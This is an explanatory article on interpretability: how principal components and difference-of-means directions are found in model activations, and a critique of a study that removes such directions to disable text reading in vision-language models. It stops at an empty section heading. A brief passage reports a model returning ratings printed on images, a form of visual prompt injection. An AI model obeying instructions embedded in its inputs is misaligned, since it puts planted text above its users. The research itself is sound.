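# Low-dimensional structure in model activations: can a leading principal component carry a capability and transfer across datasets?

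## Activations, principal components and what it means to remove one

A neural network, such as a language model, turns its input into lists of numbers and transforms them in steps to produce an output. The intermediate lists are the network's activations. Each usually has thousands of entries, so the network could spread what it extracts from a sentence or an image over thousands of independent quantities. Several studies nevertheless report that a whole capability depends on one or a few directions among those thousands, and that a direction learned from one dataset has the same effect on others. If these studies are right, very different inputs pass through a common internal pathway, and an engineer could monitor a capability or switch it off by reading or changing a few numbers.

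The clearest recent example is *Where Vision Becomes Text* (Steinberg and Gal, 2026), which examined five vision-language models (language models that also accept images). It reported that the models' ability to read text in photographs depends on a few directions in their activations, and that these directions transfer to other datasets. Other researchers have made related claims about logical reasoning, truthfulness and the personas that models adopt. Most of this work uses the same few tools, and most of the disagreements are about what those tools can establish.

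### Tokens, layers and directions

A language model cuts text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and assigns each token a vector, meaning an ordered list of numbers. A vision-language model also converts an image into a series of such vectors, one for each image token. All of them then pass through a stack of layers; Qwen3-VL-4B, one of the models in the text-reading study, has 36. Each layer contains an attention module, which moves information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms each position separately. Both modules add their output to the existing vector instead of overwriting it. After layer ℓ the vector for a token is therefore

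h_ℓ = h₀ + Σ (attention output of layer k + MLP output of layer k), summed over k = 1 … ℓ,

where h₀ is the vector that entered the first layer. This running sum is the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, describe it as a communication channel that all components share. Later layers have nothing else to read from, which makes it the natural place to intervene.

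A concept might lie along any direction in activation space and need not match a single entry of the vector. Nothing in the arithmetic of the residual stream singles out individual entries, and rotating all the axes together would preserve the computation. A direction is a unit vector v, and the coordinate of an activation h along it is the dot product h·v. According to the linear representation hypothesis, this coordinate measures how strongly a concept is present, and changing it changes the model's behaviour accordingly.

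Barez and colleagues distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, which covers all concepts, from a weak one, which covers some. They find good support for the weak version and a fair number of counterexamples to the strong one, such as features that several interacting subspaces carry jointly. They also discuss the superposition hypothesis, which holds that models encode more features than their activations have dimensions. A space of d dimensions fits at most d mutually perpendicular directions, so under superposition many features must overlap slightly. Deleting one direction would then slightly weaken many others. This is one way removing a capability can cause collateral damage, meaning losses on tasks that do not need it.

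### Why researchers subtract first

Raw activations mix everything the model represents, including topic, format, position in the sequence and language. Any one property usually accounts for a small part of the variance, and in some models the first principal component of raw activations explains most of the variance but carries little content. Researchers therefore prefer to compare matched pairs of inputs. Steinberg and Gal ran each photograph through the model twice, once unchanged and once with the text painted out, and subtracted the second activation from the first. This cancels whatever the two runs share and leaves a difference vector containing what the edit changed, which is mainly the text but could also include traces of the painting-out.

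The simplest summary of n difference vectors d₁, …, dₙ is their average, μ. Researchers call it the difference of means because it equals the mean activation on inputs with the property minus the mean activation on inputs without it. Computing it doesn't require matched pairs, so the two sets of examples can be unrelated.

Principal component analysis (PCA) answers another question: along which direction do the vectors vary most? Its starting point is the covariance matrix

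C = (1/n) Σ (dᵢ − μ)(dᵢ − μ)ᵀ.

For any unit vector v, the variance of the data along v is vᵀCv, where C is the covariance matrix. Maximising this variance over unit vectors gives the equation Cv = λv. The solutions are the eigenvectors of C, the directions that the matrix stretches without turning, and each eigenvalue λ is the variance along its eigenvector. The eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue is the first principal component, PC1. The next largest gives PC2, at right angles to PC1, and so on. Since the eigenvalues add up to the total variance, PC1 explains a share of λ₁ divided by their sum.

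### Centring, in an example small enough to check by hand

The formula for C first subtracts the mean from every vector, a step called centring. For difference vectors, centring can determine the result, because the mean is often what the researcher hoped to find.

The four two-dimensional difference vectors (5, 1), (3, −1), (5, −1) and (3, 1) have mean (4, 0). All four pairs shift strongly to the right, with a little scatter around that mean. PCA without mean subtraction depends on the squared entries of these vectors. Subtracting the mean first changes the vectors to (1, 1), (−1, −1), (1, −1) and (−1, 1).

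| | Squares along first axis | Squares along second axis | Total | Share of PC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean kept | 25 + 9 + 25 + 9 = 68 | 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4 | 72 | 94% |
| Mean subtracted | 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4 | 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4 | 8 | 50% |

The cross terms cancel in both cases, so these sums are the eigenvalues up to a factor of four. With the mean kept, PC1 is (1, 0), the direction of the common shift. Subtracting the mean leaves the same scatter in every direction, so any unit vector explains 50% of it and PC1 is arbitrary.

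Leaving out the centring step replaces C with C + μμᵀ, so a large mean pulls the first eigenvector towards itself. *Principal Component Analysis for Multivariate Extremes* (2026), a statistics paper, describes the first eigenvector in uncentred PCA as mixing variance with mean offset and tending to line up with the overall mean. In the example, 94% mostly reflects how large the common shift is compared with the scatter, and 50% describes the shape of the scatter alone. Both figures are correct, so a quoted percentage means little unless its author states whether the data were centred. This applies to the 72.9% that Steinberg and Gal report for PC1 in text reading, since "PCA on the differences" could describe either method.

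Despite its name, the Center PCA variant in *EasySteer* (2025), a software framework, returns the same PC1 as *uncentred* PCA on the differences. It subtracts the midpoint of each pair from both members and runs PCA on the results, which are +d/2 and −d/2 for every pair and so always have an overall mean of zero. *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025) describes a third recipe, which multiplies each difference by +1 or −1 at random before PCA. If the signs in the example are +, +, −, −, the mean becomes zero and PC1 again captures 68 of 72. Random signs thus tend to keep centring from removing the common shift.

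How PC1 relates to the difference of means depends on how the shifts vary between pairs. If every pair shifts along the same direction u but by varying amounts, the mean difference and PC1 both point along u, whether or not the differences are centred. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) works through the idealised case where every pair shifts by exactly the same vector. The mean of the differences then recovers the shift exactly, whereas PCA finds the direction of highest variance among the differences. After centring, these differences have no variance, and in real data any remaining noise would determine PC1.

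Actual models fall somewhere in between. In *HeadEdit*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured the overlap in three small language models that had to decide whether a question required an external tool. They computed the first eight centred components of the paired differences and found that this subspace contained 80% of the mean's squared length for Gemma, 62% for Qwen and 43% for Llama. When they made the mean direction one of the eight components for Llama, the accuracy of the tool decision rose from 65.6% to 66.8%, and the share of necessary tool calls that the model still made rose from 94.0% to 97.5%. These gains are modest, and He and colleagues do not claim that other models need the same correction. But a study that keeps only PC1 risks losing more of the mean than one that keeps eight components.

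### Projecting out, and the other things one can do with a direction

Given a direction v of unit length, researchers remove it from an activation h while the model runs by computing

h′ = h − (h·v)v.

The term (h·v)v is the part of h that lies along v. Subtracting it sets h's coordinate along v to zero and leaves the part of h perpendicular to v unchanged. Removing several principal components means subtracting the corresponding term for each.

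Projecting out a direction removes an activation's whole coordinate along it, including any part that the text did not cause. In the hand-worked example, let the activation be (7, 2) on a photograph with text and (2, 1) on the same photograph with the text painted out. Their difference is (5, 1), the first of the four vectors above. With v = (1, 0), the coordinate h·v is 7, and projecting out v gives h′ = (0, 2). The text accounts for only 5 of that 7, but projection also deletes the other 2, because the formula acts on the whole activation and does not use the matched input. The model then continues with a coordinate of zero, which neither photograph produced. If performance falls, some of the fall could come from losing the other 2, which may have served another purpose.

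A gentler intervention would set the coordinate to 2, its value on the painted-out photograph, and yield (2, 2). This is a form of patching, which replaces part or all of an activation with its value from a run on another input. Patching keeps the coordinate in a range that the model produces, but unlike projection, it needs a matched input for every test case.

The effect also depends on how much of the component is subtracted. He et al. multiply the subtracted term by a gain α. Values between 0 and 1 weaken the component, 1 removes it, and larger values reverse its sign. Steinberg and Gal fix α at 1 and apply the projection to every image and text token, both while the model processes the prompt and while it generates the answer. This makes the intervention heavy even when the subspace has only one dimension.

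Steering adds a vector to an activation instead of removing a component from it. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (Ye, Ran and colleagues, 2026) writes the new activation as h + αv, where α sets the strength. The sign of v matters here, but PCA leaves it undetermined because v and −v explain the same variance. *EasySteer* chooses the sign afterwards so that examples with the property score higher on average. The sign doesn't affect projection, because v occurs twice in the formula and the sign cancels.

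A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, that a researcher trains to predict a property from activations without changing them. Its weights also define a direction. A probe's success shows that the information is present in the activations, but not whether later layers use it.

### How PCA compares with simpler methods

Once the activation vectors are collected, PCA needs no labels, while the difference of means and the probe both use them. Recent benchmarks suggest that labels help a great deal. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested a range of methods on 500 concepts in two sizes of the language model Gemma 2. For detection, it scored texts by their activations' coordinates along each method's direction and computed the AUROC, a measure of ranking on which 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The difference of means reached 0.942, a linear probe 0.940 and PCA 0.652. For steering,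 a language model graded the output on a scale from 0 to 2. The difference of means scored 0.239, PCA 0.105 and the probe 0.098, all far below the 0.894 for ordinary prompting. The probe was nearly the best method for detection but slightly worse than PCA for steering, so detecting a concept and steering with it evidently require different directions, at least sometimes.

PCA also scored well below other methods in two other benchmarks. *CLaS-Bench* (2026) measures how well each method makes a model answer in a chosen language, across 32 languages. On Llama 3.1 8B, the difference of means scored 84.5 out of 100, a probe 48.6 and PCA 15.1. *SwordBench* (2026), which uses image representations, reports detection scores of 0.59 to 0.66 for PCA in three data set-ups, against 0.99 to 1.0 for linear classifiers.

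The text-reading study applied PCA to different inputs, so these numbers can't be used to judge its result. Wu and colleagues applied PCA to the centred activations of texts that all contained the concept. If every text is about the Golden Gate Bridge, centring removes what they share, so the leading component is unlikely to represent the bridge. *CLaS-Bench* likewise takes 20 components from centred activations in the target language alone. A variant in *AxBench* that applies PCA to differences between randomly paired examples did a little better, with an AUROC of 0.712, although random pairing often puts two texts of the same kind together.

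PCA does better when the differences are properly matched. Ye and colleagues steered Gemma 2 9B towards 20 targets, such as mentioning coffee or sounding angry, and reported the best success rate over a grid of layers and steering strengths. When they read activations at the last token of the prompt, PCA on differences succeeded in 82.7% of cases, the difference of means in 76.7%, and PCA on raw activations in 43.0%. When they averaged activations over a prompt and its answer, the rates were 82.6%, 78.6% and 10.2%, in the same order. Their PCA on differences was centred, so the common shift must have varied enough from pair to pair for PCA to find a useful direction.

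He and colleagues made a closer comparison as part of their baselines. They computed PC1 of the centred differences and the mean difference from the same pairs, then tested both with the same candidate layers and strengths on three tasks in each of three models. The mean gave higher accuracy in five of the nine settings, PC1 in three, and they tied in one. The mean's largest lead was 6.3 percentage points and PC1's was 1.7. PC1 of matched differences is a respectable way to find a direction, but these results don't suggest that it finds a better one than averaging does. A study that uses PC1 should also report results for the mean difference.

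### Four claims that are easy to run together

The claim that a component "carries" a capability can mean any of four things, and evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the others.

The weakest claim is that the component explains variance. This describes a collection of vectors and involves no change to the model. Variance can be a poor guide to importance. *Representation biases* (2025) illustrates this with a network that had to classify inputs by an easy feature and a hard one. Both features played the same role in the final step, a binary decision from the last internal representation, but the easy one explained over 50% of the variance in that representation and the hard one about 5%. Keeping only the leading component would have lost half of what the network was doing.

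A component is necessary for a capability if removing it makes the model perform worse on tasks that need that capability. Removal may also damage the model in general, so the experimenter needs to test the model on tasks that do not need the capability, and to test the effect of removing another direction of comparable size. A direction can be necessary without being unique. Arditi and colleagues (2024) reported a single direction for the refusal of harmful requests, and Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, found several distinct ones.

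To test sufficiency, the researcher instead keeps the component, replaces everything else at that point with an uninformative baseline such as the average activation, and checks whether the capability survives. Researchers run this test less often, and it is much harder to pass, because a model that can't read without PC1 may also need dozens of other directions to read. Sufficiency is more relevant than necessity to the claim that a capability is low-dimensional, meaning that a few numbers hold what the model needs.

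A direction transfers if, once learned on one dataset, it has the same effect on another without refitting. Transfer is the main evidence for shared pathways, since a direction that merely fitted the quirks of one set of photographs should fail on the next. However, removing a direction that the model depends on for nearly everything would also lower accuracy on any dataset, including accuracy at reading. Transferred damage therefore supports a shared reading pathway only to the extent that the damage is specific to reading on both datasets.

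## Text reading in vision-language models: what is lost when leading components are removed

Steinberg and Gal's February 2026 study of text reading measured how much variance the leading components explain and how removing them affects reading accuracy and performance on other visual tasks. No experiment kept only the leading components, so the study did not test whether they are sufficient for reading. The largest effects are hard to dismiss, but the tables contradict each other in several places, and some of the more surprising conclusions depend on the contradictory results.

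### From photographs to directions

The photographs come from *EgoTextVQA*, a benchmark by Zhou, Xiao and colleagues (2025) with about 1,500 videos filmed from the viewpoint of someone driving or doing housework, and 7,000 questions about the text in view. The best of the ten models they tested answered about 33% of the questions correctly. In Steinberg and Gal's version, which uses still images, Qwen3-VL-4B lost 86.1 percentage points in one experiment, so it must have originally scored at least 86.1%. This version is evidently much easier, so "reading" here probably means something close to transcribing a visible sign or label.

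To make each pair, Steinberg and Gal took the dataset's annotated text boxes, enlarged them by 10%, and had an inpainting model (one that fills in missing parts of an image) paint over the contents. They checked 50 random results by eye. They then computed the difference vectors for 315 pairs in each model and applied PCA to them separately at each layer. They tested the models on other photographs, projecting out between one and ten components at one or several layers, and recorded how many answers each model still got right.

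An answer counts as right if it contains the correct text or the correct text contains it, ignoring case and punctuation. This rule is lenient, but a vision-language model that judged a subset of the answers agreed with it 97% of the time. The models always chose the most probable next token, so Steinberg and Gal ran each experiment once and give no error bars. This removes the randomness of generation, but the results still depend on which photographs were in the test set. The paper doesn't give the size of the test set, but it may have had 194 questions, because all 14 reading losses in the main table for Qwen3-VL-4B correspond to whole numbers of questions out of 194 (86.1%, for example, is 167 of 194). If it did, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 3.6 pp, so gaps of one or two points are weak evidence of a real difference.

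The paper also doesn't report what question accompanied the photographs when Steinberg and Gal collected the activations. If the question was about the text on a sign, the model could answer it for the original photograph but not for the painted copy. The difference vector would then include the difference between answerable and unanswerable questions. Removing that direction might lower reading accuracy by making the model behave as though there were nothing to read, even if the text had reached the later layers intact.

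### Two ways of feeding in an image

All five models start with a vision encoder, a separate network that turns patches of the image into vectors. A small MLP then converts these vectors into tokens of the size the language model expects. In the simplest arrangement, all the image tokens enter at the language model's input. *InternVL3.5* (2025) summarises this design as encoder, MLP, language model. Phi-4-multimodal works in much the same way, but it also has adapters, small sets of extra trained weights, added to every linear layer of the language model for use with images (*Phi-4-Mini Technical Report*, 2025). Steinberg and Gal call these two models single-stage.

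The three Qwen3-VL models use a technique from *DeepStack* (2024), which feeds image tokens into several layers of the language model instead of only the first. According to *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025), the models extract features from three levels of the vision encoder, ranging from simple visual detail to more abstract content, convert each set with its own MLP, and add the results to the residual stream at the language model's first three layers.

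Steinberg and Gal removed components one layer at a time to find where removal harms reading most. Qwen3-VL-4B was most sensitive at layers 16 to 20 of 36, and Qwen3-VL-8B at layer 17 of 36. The single-stage models were most sensitive much earlier, InternVL3.5-4B at layers 2 and 3 of 36 and Phi-4 at layers 3 to 9 of 32. Steinberg and Gal call these layers bottlenecks and attribute the difference to how images enter the models. In their account, DeepStack uses the early layers to combine visual features, so reading can happen later, in the middle of the network, whereas a single-stage model has to process text immediately.

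One pair of models strengthens this comparison because both seem to have started from the same language model. *InternVL3.5* lists Qwen3-4B as the language model inside InternVL3.5-4B, and Qwen3-VL-4B also has a Qwen3 language model with 36 layers. If so, whatever moved the sensitive layers must have come from the vision side or from later training. DeepStack is only one of several possible causes, because the vision encoders and the training data also differ. All the DeepStack models also come from one developer.

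The smallest model, Qwen3-VL-2B, doesn't fit the account well. Steinberg and Gal describe its sensitive region in different places as layers 8 to 10, layers 8 to 15 and layer 12, with a further peak at layers 25 and 26. Its largest single-layer loss, 62.4 pp, occurs at layer 26 of 28, far from the middle. They suggest that the small model reuses its circuits and that the late peak reflects formatting the answer for output, and they infer that larger models develop more compact reading circuits. They present these ideas as guesses, and the evidence covers only three model sizes from one family.

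In Qwen3-VL-4B, DeepStack has added all its visual features by the third layer, but reading is most fragile around the eighteenth. Shalankin (2026), in *Don't Look at the Numbers*, printed instructions such as "Rate this image as 8/10" on 700 street photographs and trained probes to tell which of six numbers each image contained. In a variant of Qwen3-VL-4B, a probe reached 98.5% accuracy by layer 7, so the number is available well before the layers where Steinberg and Gal find the greatest damage. The two findings are compatible, since a model may extract information early and use it later. Together they suggest that layers 16 to 20 are where the model passes on or uses what it has read, rather than where it recognises the characters.

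### One component or ten

Steinberg and Gal report their most complete results for Qwen3-VL-4B, so it is the best model for comparing the variance a component explains with the effect of removing it. PC1 explains 72.9% of the variance in the differences at layer 17. The table shows how many percentage points of reading accuracy the model lost when they removed the leading components at that layer or at a run of layers around it. Dashes mark combinations they don't report.

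| Components removed at each layer | Layer 17 | Layers 17–19 | Layers 17–20 | Layers 16–20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PC1 | 32.0 | – | – | 86.1 |
| First 3 | 41.2 | 58.2 | 53.1 | 76.3 |
| First 5 | 53.6 | 56.2 | 64.9 | – |
| First 10 | 54.6 | – | – | – |

At layer 17, removing PC1, which explains 72.9% of the variance, lowers accuracy by 32.0 percentage points. This is roughly a third of the model's original accuracy, which was between 86.1% and 100%. Removing the next four components as well lowers accuracy by another 21.6 points, although together they explain at most the remaining 27.1% of the variance. Relative to the variance explained, this loss is at least 1.8 times as large as the loss from removing PC1. Going from five removed components to ten lowers accuracy by only 1.0 point more, which would be two questions out of 194. With ten components removed, the model still answers at least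 31% of the questions correctly.

The model must still have some information it can use to read text. Part of it could lie in directions outside the top ten. Later layers could also restore some of what the projection deleted, since they add to the residual stream and can use other directions to write the same information back. Removing a component at several consecutive layers makes this recovery harder, which may be why removing PC1 has so much more effect across layers 16 to 20. Removing it there lowers accuracy by 86.1 percentage points and leaves at most 13.9% of the answers correct.

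That 86.1 pp result is the best evidence in the study that reading depends on very few directions, though not necessarily on just one. Steinberg and Gal ran PCA separately at each layer, so removing PC1 across five layers means removing five vectors, and they don't report how similar these are. If the vectors nearly coincide, the result concerns a single direction that persists through the middle of the network. If they differ a good deal, the model has lost something closer to a five-dimensional subspace, which would still be a very small part of its 2,560-dimensional activations.

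Removing more components, or removing them at more layers, can lower accuracy less. Removing three components across layers 16 to 20 lowers it by 76.3 pp, compared with 86.1 pp for PC1 alone, presumably because components can partly offset one another. Removing five components at layer 18 lowers accuracy by 72.7 pp, but removing five at layers 17 and 19 as well lowers it by only 56.2 pp. At layer 2, InternVL loses 68.0 pp without PC1 and 54.6 pp without the first five components. The accuracy lost by removing a component therefore doesn't measure the share of reading ability it contains.

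In Qwen3-VL-4B, PC1 explains most of the variance between photographs with and without text. Removing it at five layers eliminates most of the model's ability to read, though removing it at layer 17 alone leaves about two thirds of the accuracy. PC1 could carry "most of the capability" in either of these senses without containing what the model has read. It provides a single number for each token, and a model that transcribes signs has to distinguish thousands of words. Because PC1 comes from comparing photographs with and without text, it could plausibly register that there is text to be used, while many other directions hold the words themselves. Losing that signal might stop the model from reading just as effectively as losing the words would.

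In Shalankin's experiment with printed numbers, PC1 explained less than 25% of the variance, which is compatible with this. Shalankin concludes that text processing for judgements works differently from ordinary text recognition, but a simpler explanation may be that the two experiments vary different things. The printed instructions differ only in the number, whereas a photograph and its painted copy differ in whether there is any text. Variation between words could easily need more dimensions than the difference between text and no text.

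Steinberg and Gal also compare models by how much accuracy they lose, and this comparison seems to contain a mistake. They write that removing five components at layer 17 leaves Qwen3-VL-4B with about 20% accuracy and Qwen3-VL-8B with 42.3%, and suggest that the larger model's wider activations store reading ability more redundantly. But Qwen3-VL-4B started with at least 86.1% accuracy and lost 53.6 pp, so it must have kept between 32.5% and 46.4%. The 20% figure would fit layer 18, where the loss was 72.7 pp. At layer 17, the two models may have kept about the same accuracy, so the claim about redundancy has little support.

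### Is it the text, or the painting-over?

Painting over text also blurs textures, leaves faint seams and may remove part of an object, and the leading component might reflect any of these changes. Steinberg and Gal therefore repeated the procedure with two other methods of hiding the text and, as a control, with boxes placed on parts of each photograph that had no text. The boxes matched the text regions in number, area and proportions.

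| What changed in the copy | Variance explained by PC1 | Reading accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|
| Text, painted over with LaMa (the default) | 72.9% | 69.6 pp |
| Text, painted over with SDXL | 71.2% | 67.8 pp |
| Text, blurred | 68.4% | 64.2 pp |
| Random regions, painted over | 12.3% | 0.1 pp |

Three rather different ways of hiding text give similar results, while removing the directions found by editing other parts of the image has almost no effect on the model's reading. This control rules out the most obvious objection, because the leading component evidently depends on hiding the text, not just on editing the image.

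The table's first row can be misread as describing a single component, but it combines figures from two layers. The 72.9% is the share of variance explained by PC1 at layer 17, while Steinberg and Gal elsewhere give 69.6 pp as the loss at layer 18. Removing PC1 alone at layer 17 caused a loss of 32.0 pp. In a test of 194 questions, one question accounts for 0.5 pp, so the 0.1 pp loss for the random region must come from a larger test or from an average over several runs. Steinberg and Gal don't specify which.

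Steinberg and Gal don't report removing a random direction, or one chosen to change the activations by as much as the text components do. A random direction would be a weak control because, in a space of 2,560 dimensions, it accounts on average for only 1/2,560 of an activation's squared length, or about 0.04%, so removing it would hardly disturb the model. A stronger control would remove directions unrelated to text along which the activations have equally large coordinates. The random regions come closer to this, since they produce directions by the same procedure, but the paper doesn't report how much of the activation each projection removes. If the activations have large coordinates along the text components on every token, projecting those components out could push the model into a state it never normally enters.

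Performance on other tasks partly fills this gap. Removing PC1 across layers 16 to 20 in Qwen3-VL-4B nearly eliminated reading, but it left accuracy on spatial questions within 0.5 pp of normal and lowered counting accuracy by about 2 pp. The removal therefore probably did not take away something essential to all of the model's processing.

These tasks still differ from reading in the output they require. The answer to a counting question is a number, while a reading question may require the model to copy any string of characters exactly. The projection applies to answer tokens as well as image tokens, so it could interfere with copying in general. A simple way to check would be to type the same words into the prompt and ask the model, with the components removed, to repeat them. If it could, the damage would be specific to text in images. Steinberg and Gal don't report such a test.

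### Removing attention heads instead

Steinberg and Gal also looked for the attention heads that Qwen3-VL-4B might use for reading. Each attention module has many heads that work in parallel. For each head, they divided its attention to text regions by its attention to the background. They then set the output of the 93 heads with the highest ratios to zero and compared the effect with that of zeroing 93 randomly chosen heads, averaged over ten draws.

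Removing the text-selective heads lowered reading by 8.2 pp and raised counting by 5.0 pp. Removing random heads lowered reading by 2.1 ± 1.5 pp and counting by 6.8 ± 2.1 pp, so the selected heads clearly differ from random ones on both measures. This is Steinberg and Gal's only comparison with random interventions of the same nominal size, and it gives some independent support to the idea that the middle layers have a special role in reading. However, the model keeps most of its reading ability without these heads, whereas removing PC1 at one layer lowers reading by 32.0 pp.

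Most of the 93 heads also gave text regions only slightly more attention than the background, since the highest ratio was 1.41 and the twentieth highest was 1.10. According to the text, these heads are in layers 17 to 24, but nine of the twenty most selective ones are in layers 8, 12 and 16.

A more basic problem is that the head counts do not match. Steinberg and Gal ranked 720 heads, 20 in each of 36 layers, but *Qwen3 Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) gives 32 per layer for Qwen3-4B, or 1,152 in total. None of the twenty most selective heads has an index above 19, as one would expect if the ranking had covered only the first 20 heads in each layer. In that case, it missed more than a third of the heads. If the software instead divided each layer's output into 20 equal blocks, the paper's "heads" would not correspond to the model's actual heads. Either way, the comparison with random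 selections still shows that the chosen parts of the network matter more for reading than others do, but it is weaker evidence about which heads are responsible.

### Damage to other abilities

Steinberg and Gal tested whether removing components also harmed performance on three benchmarks that they describe as visual tasks without reading: CountBench (counting objects), EmbSpatial (spatial relations), and RealWorldQA (general questions about everyday photographs). For each model, the table lists one or two removals and the change from normal accuracy in percentage points.

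| Model | Removed | Reading | Counting | Spatial | General |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | First 5, layers 17–19 | −56.2 | +4.3 | −2.0 | +1.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | PC1, layers 16–20 | −86.1 | −1.7 | −0.5 | −10.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | First 5, layers 17–19 | unclear | +2.9 | −3.0 | −14.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | First 5, layer 12 | unclear | +5.6 | −6.0 | −6.0 |
| Phi-4 | First 3, layer 8 | −38.6 | +4.3 | −13.2 | −12.5 |
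| InternVL3.5-4B | PC1, layer 2 | −68.0 | −9.7 | −44.2 | −22.0 |
| InternVL3.5-4B | First 5, layers 19–22 | −73.2 | −0.5 | −3.7 | +1.0 |

Two reading entries must stay blank because it is unclear whether the figures in the detailed tables for the 2B and 8B models are losses or remaining accuracy. The Phi-4 table has the same ambiguity, but its figures must be losses because the lowest, 7.7 and 6.2, are for layers 16 and 28, where Steinberg and Gal expected little effect.

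Qwen3-VL-4B is the most favourable case, losing more than half of its reading ability and little else when five components are removed at layers 17 to 19. Steinberg and Gal conclude that it has a modular reading circuit, which could be removed without disturbing the rest of the model. However, they seem to have picked this intervention as the best of the 14 after seeing the results, so a fresh set of questions would be needed to confirm that it is this selective. The sample may also be small. This model's general scores are all whole percentages and its spatial scores are all multiples of half a percentage point, as they would be with 100 and 200 questions. This is puzzling, because Steinberg and Gal say that they used the complete datasets. If there were only 100 general questions, the 1.0 pp gain on them would be one more correct answer.

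Removing five components at layer 18 alone lowers the general score by 13 pp. The paper's suggested explanation is that this layer holds representations that reading shares with general visual reasoning. But the paper's preferred intervention removes the same five components at layer 18, along with those at layers 17 and 19, and the general score rises by 1 pp, so shared representations at layer 18 can't be the whole explanation.

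In Qwen3-VL-8B, the preferred intervention lowers performance on general questions by 14 percentage points. Steinberg and Gal describe this model as replicating the pattern in the 4B model, but it doesn't show the same clean separation between text reading and general question answering. Some of the general loss could be a loss of reading if RealWorldQA includes questions that depend on signs or labels. Scoring those questions separately would show how much of the loss is unrelated to reading.

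Text reading in Phi-4 does not seem to depend mainly on PC1. Steinberg and Gal found that removing PC1 at layer 8 has almost no effect in this model, while removing three components has a large effect, and they infer that several components encode its reading. Removing three components at every layer from 3 to 9 lowers reading by 64 percentage points, but it also lowers counting from 89.2% to 40.7% and general questions from 66% to 27%, so the model has lost much of its general ability to use images.

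InternVL shows the same kind of breakdown in its early layers. Removing five components at layer 2 reduces accuracy from 78.9% to 29.2% on counting, from 69.2% to 4.0% on spatial questions and from 64.0% to 6.0% on general questions. Scores this low suggest that the model had largely stopped giving usable answers. Its loss of reading at layer 2 is therefore weak evidence about a pathway for text, since almost any ability that depends on the image would have suffered. Steinberg and Gal acknowledge the breakdown and attribute it to the architecture. They argue that reading becomes closely tied to vision in general when all the image tokens enter at once.

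The paper also reports removing five components at layers 19 to 22 of InternVL, which it calls control layers because they lie far from the supposed bottleneck. Reading fell by 73.2 pp, while counting fell by 0.5 pp, spatial accuracy fell by 3.7, and the general score rose by 1.0. This effect is more selective than any the paper achieved in Qwen3-VL-4B with five components, and it suggests that reading can be separated from the rest of vision in InternVL, contrary to the paper's conclusion. The paper counts this result among interventions with minimal effect, which is true of the other tasks but plainly false of reading.

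The result undermines two claims. A single-stage model does appear to have a stage at which reading can fail while most other visual abilities survive, so the way images enter the model doesn't prevent reading from being separated from those abilities. The contrast between early and middle bottlenecks is also less clear, because InternVL's reading is about as vulnerable at layers 19 to 22 as at layer 2. Both architectures may pass text through the middle layers in a fairly separate form, and InternVL's early layers may have looked like the bottleneck because damage there disrupts everything. Testing this would require removing the same number of components at matching runs of layers in all five models.

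### Does losing the ability to read improve counting?

Steinberg and Gal report that some models count better when they can no longer read. Removing three components across layers 16 to 20 of Qwen3-VL-4B improves its counting accuracy by up to 6.9 pp, from 91.4% to 98.3%. All five models improve under at least one intervention. InternVL's largest gain is 3.3 pp, when three components are removed across layers 17 to 24. Steinberg and Gal propose that reading competes with other visual processing for capacity in the residual stream, so removing it leaves more for the rest.

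Interventions that remove more reading do not tend to improve counting more, although they should if that were so. The greatest loss of reading in Qwen3-VL-4B, 86.1 pp, comes with slightly worse counting. Removing five components at layer 16 lowers reading by only 13.4 pp and improves counting. Removing five at layers 17 to 20 lowers reading by 64.9 pp and counting by 18.5 pp. Across all 14 interventions in the main table, the correlation between reading lost and counting gained is about −0.2. Counting improves in eight and gets worse in six, and it falls by 0.5 pp on average.

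The counting figures are also unreliable. Steinberg and Gal report counting results for Qwen3-VL-4B in both the main table and a table of collateral damage, with a baseline of 91.4% in each. Twelve interventions appear in both tables, but the reported change from baseline is the same for only three.

| Intervention on Qwen3-VL-4B | Counting change, main table | Counting change, collateral-damage table |
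|---|---|---|
| First 3, layers 16–20 | +6.9 | +6.9 |
| First 5, layers 17–19 | +4.3 | +4.3 |
| First 5, layer 16 | +4.8 | +2.7 |
| First 5, layer 19 | +0.2 | +4.8 |
| First 5, layer 20 | +3.9 | 0.0 |
| First 3, layer 17 | −0.4 | +2.7 |
| First 3, layers 17–20 | −3.5 | +2.1 |

Two of the interventions help in one list and hurt in the other. The models answered deterministically, so repeating a test on the same questions should have given the same score. The lists probably come from different subsets of questions or different versions of the code, but the paper doesn't address the discrepancy. The peak gain is the same in both lists, which is some evidence for it. But if the choice of subset can move the result by four or five points, a gain of 4.3 or even 6.9 points isn't far outside what that choice alone might produce.

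Chance could account for some of the 4.3 pp gain in counting. Most of the scores in the collateral-damage table are consistent with a test of 186 counting questions. If the test was that size, the unmodified model made 16 mistakes and the gain amounts to eight more correct answers. The lenient text-matching rule might also have contributed, because the appendix applies it to these benchmarks too. Under that rule, a reply that mentions several numbers would count as correct if one of them were right, so an intervention that made the model's answers longer or vaguer could raise its score without improving its counting.

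The head experiment is the best support for the claim. Removing the text-selective heads raised counting performance by 5.0 pp, while removing random heads lowered it by 6.8 pp. This comparison doesn't depend on the principal components, and it suggests there may be a real but modest effect in Qwen3-VL-4B.

Even if the improvement in counting is real, it may come from the model no longer reading misleading text rather than from freed capacity. When Shalankin asked Qwen3-VL-8B for a plain score with no reasoning, and the photograph carried a suggested rating of 2, 4, 6 or 8, the model returned that exact number every time. If some of the counting photographs contain prices, dates or captions, a model that can no longer read them could count better for that reason alone. Measuring counting accuracy separately on photographs with and without visible text would help to tell these explanations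 apart, since misleading text can affect only the photographs that contain some, while freed capacity should help with both.

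## Directions learned from one set of photographs, tested on two other text datasets

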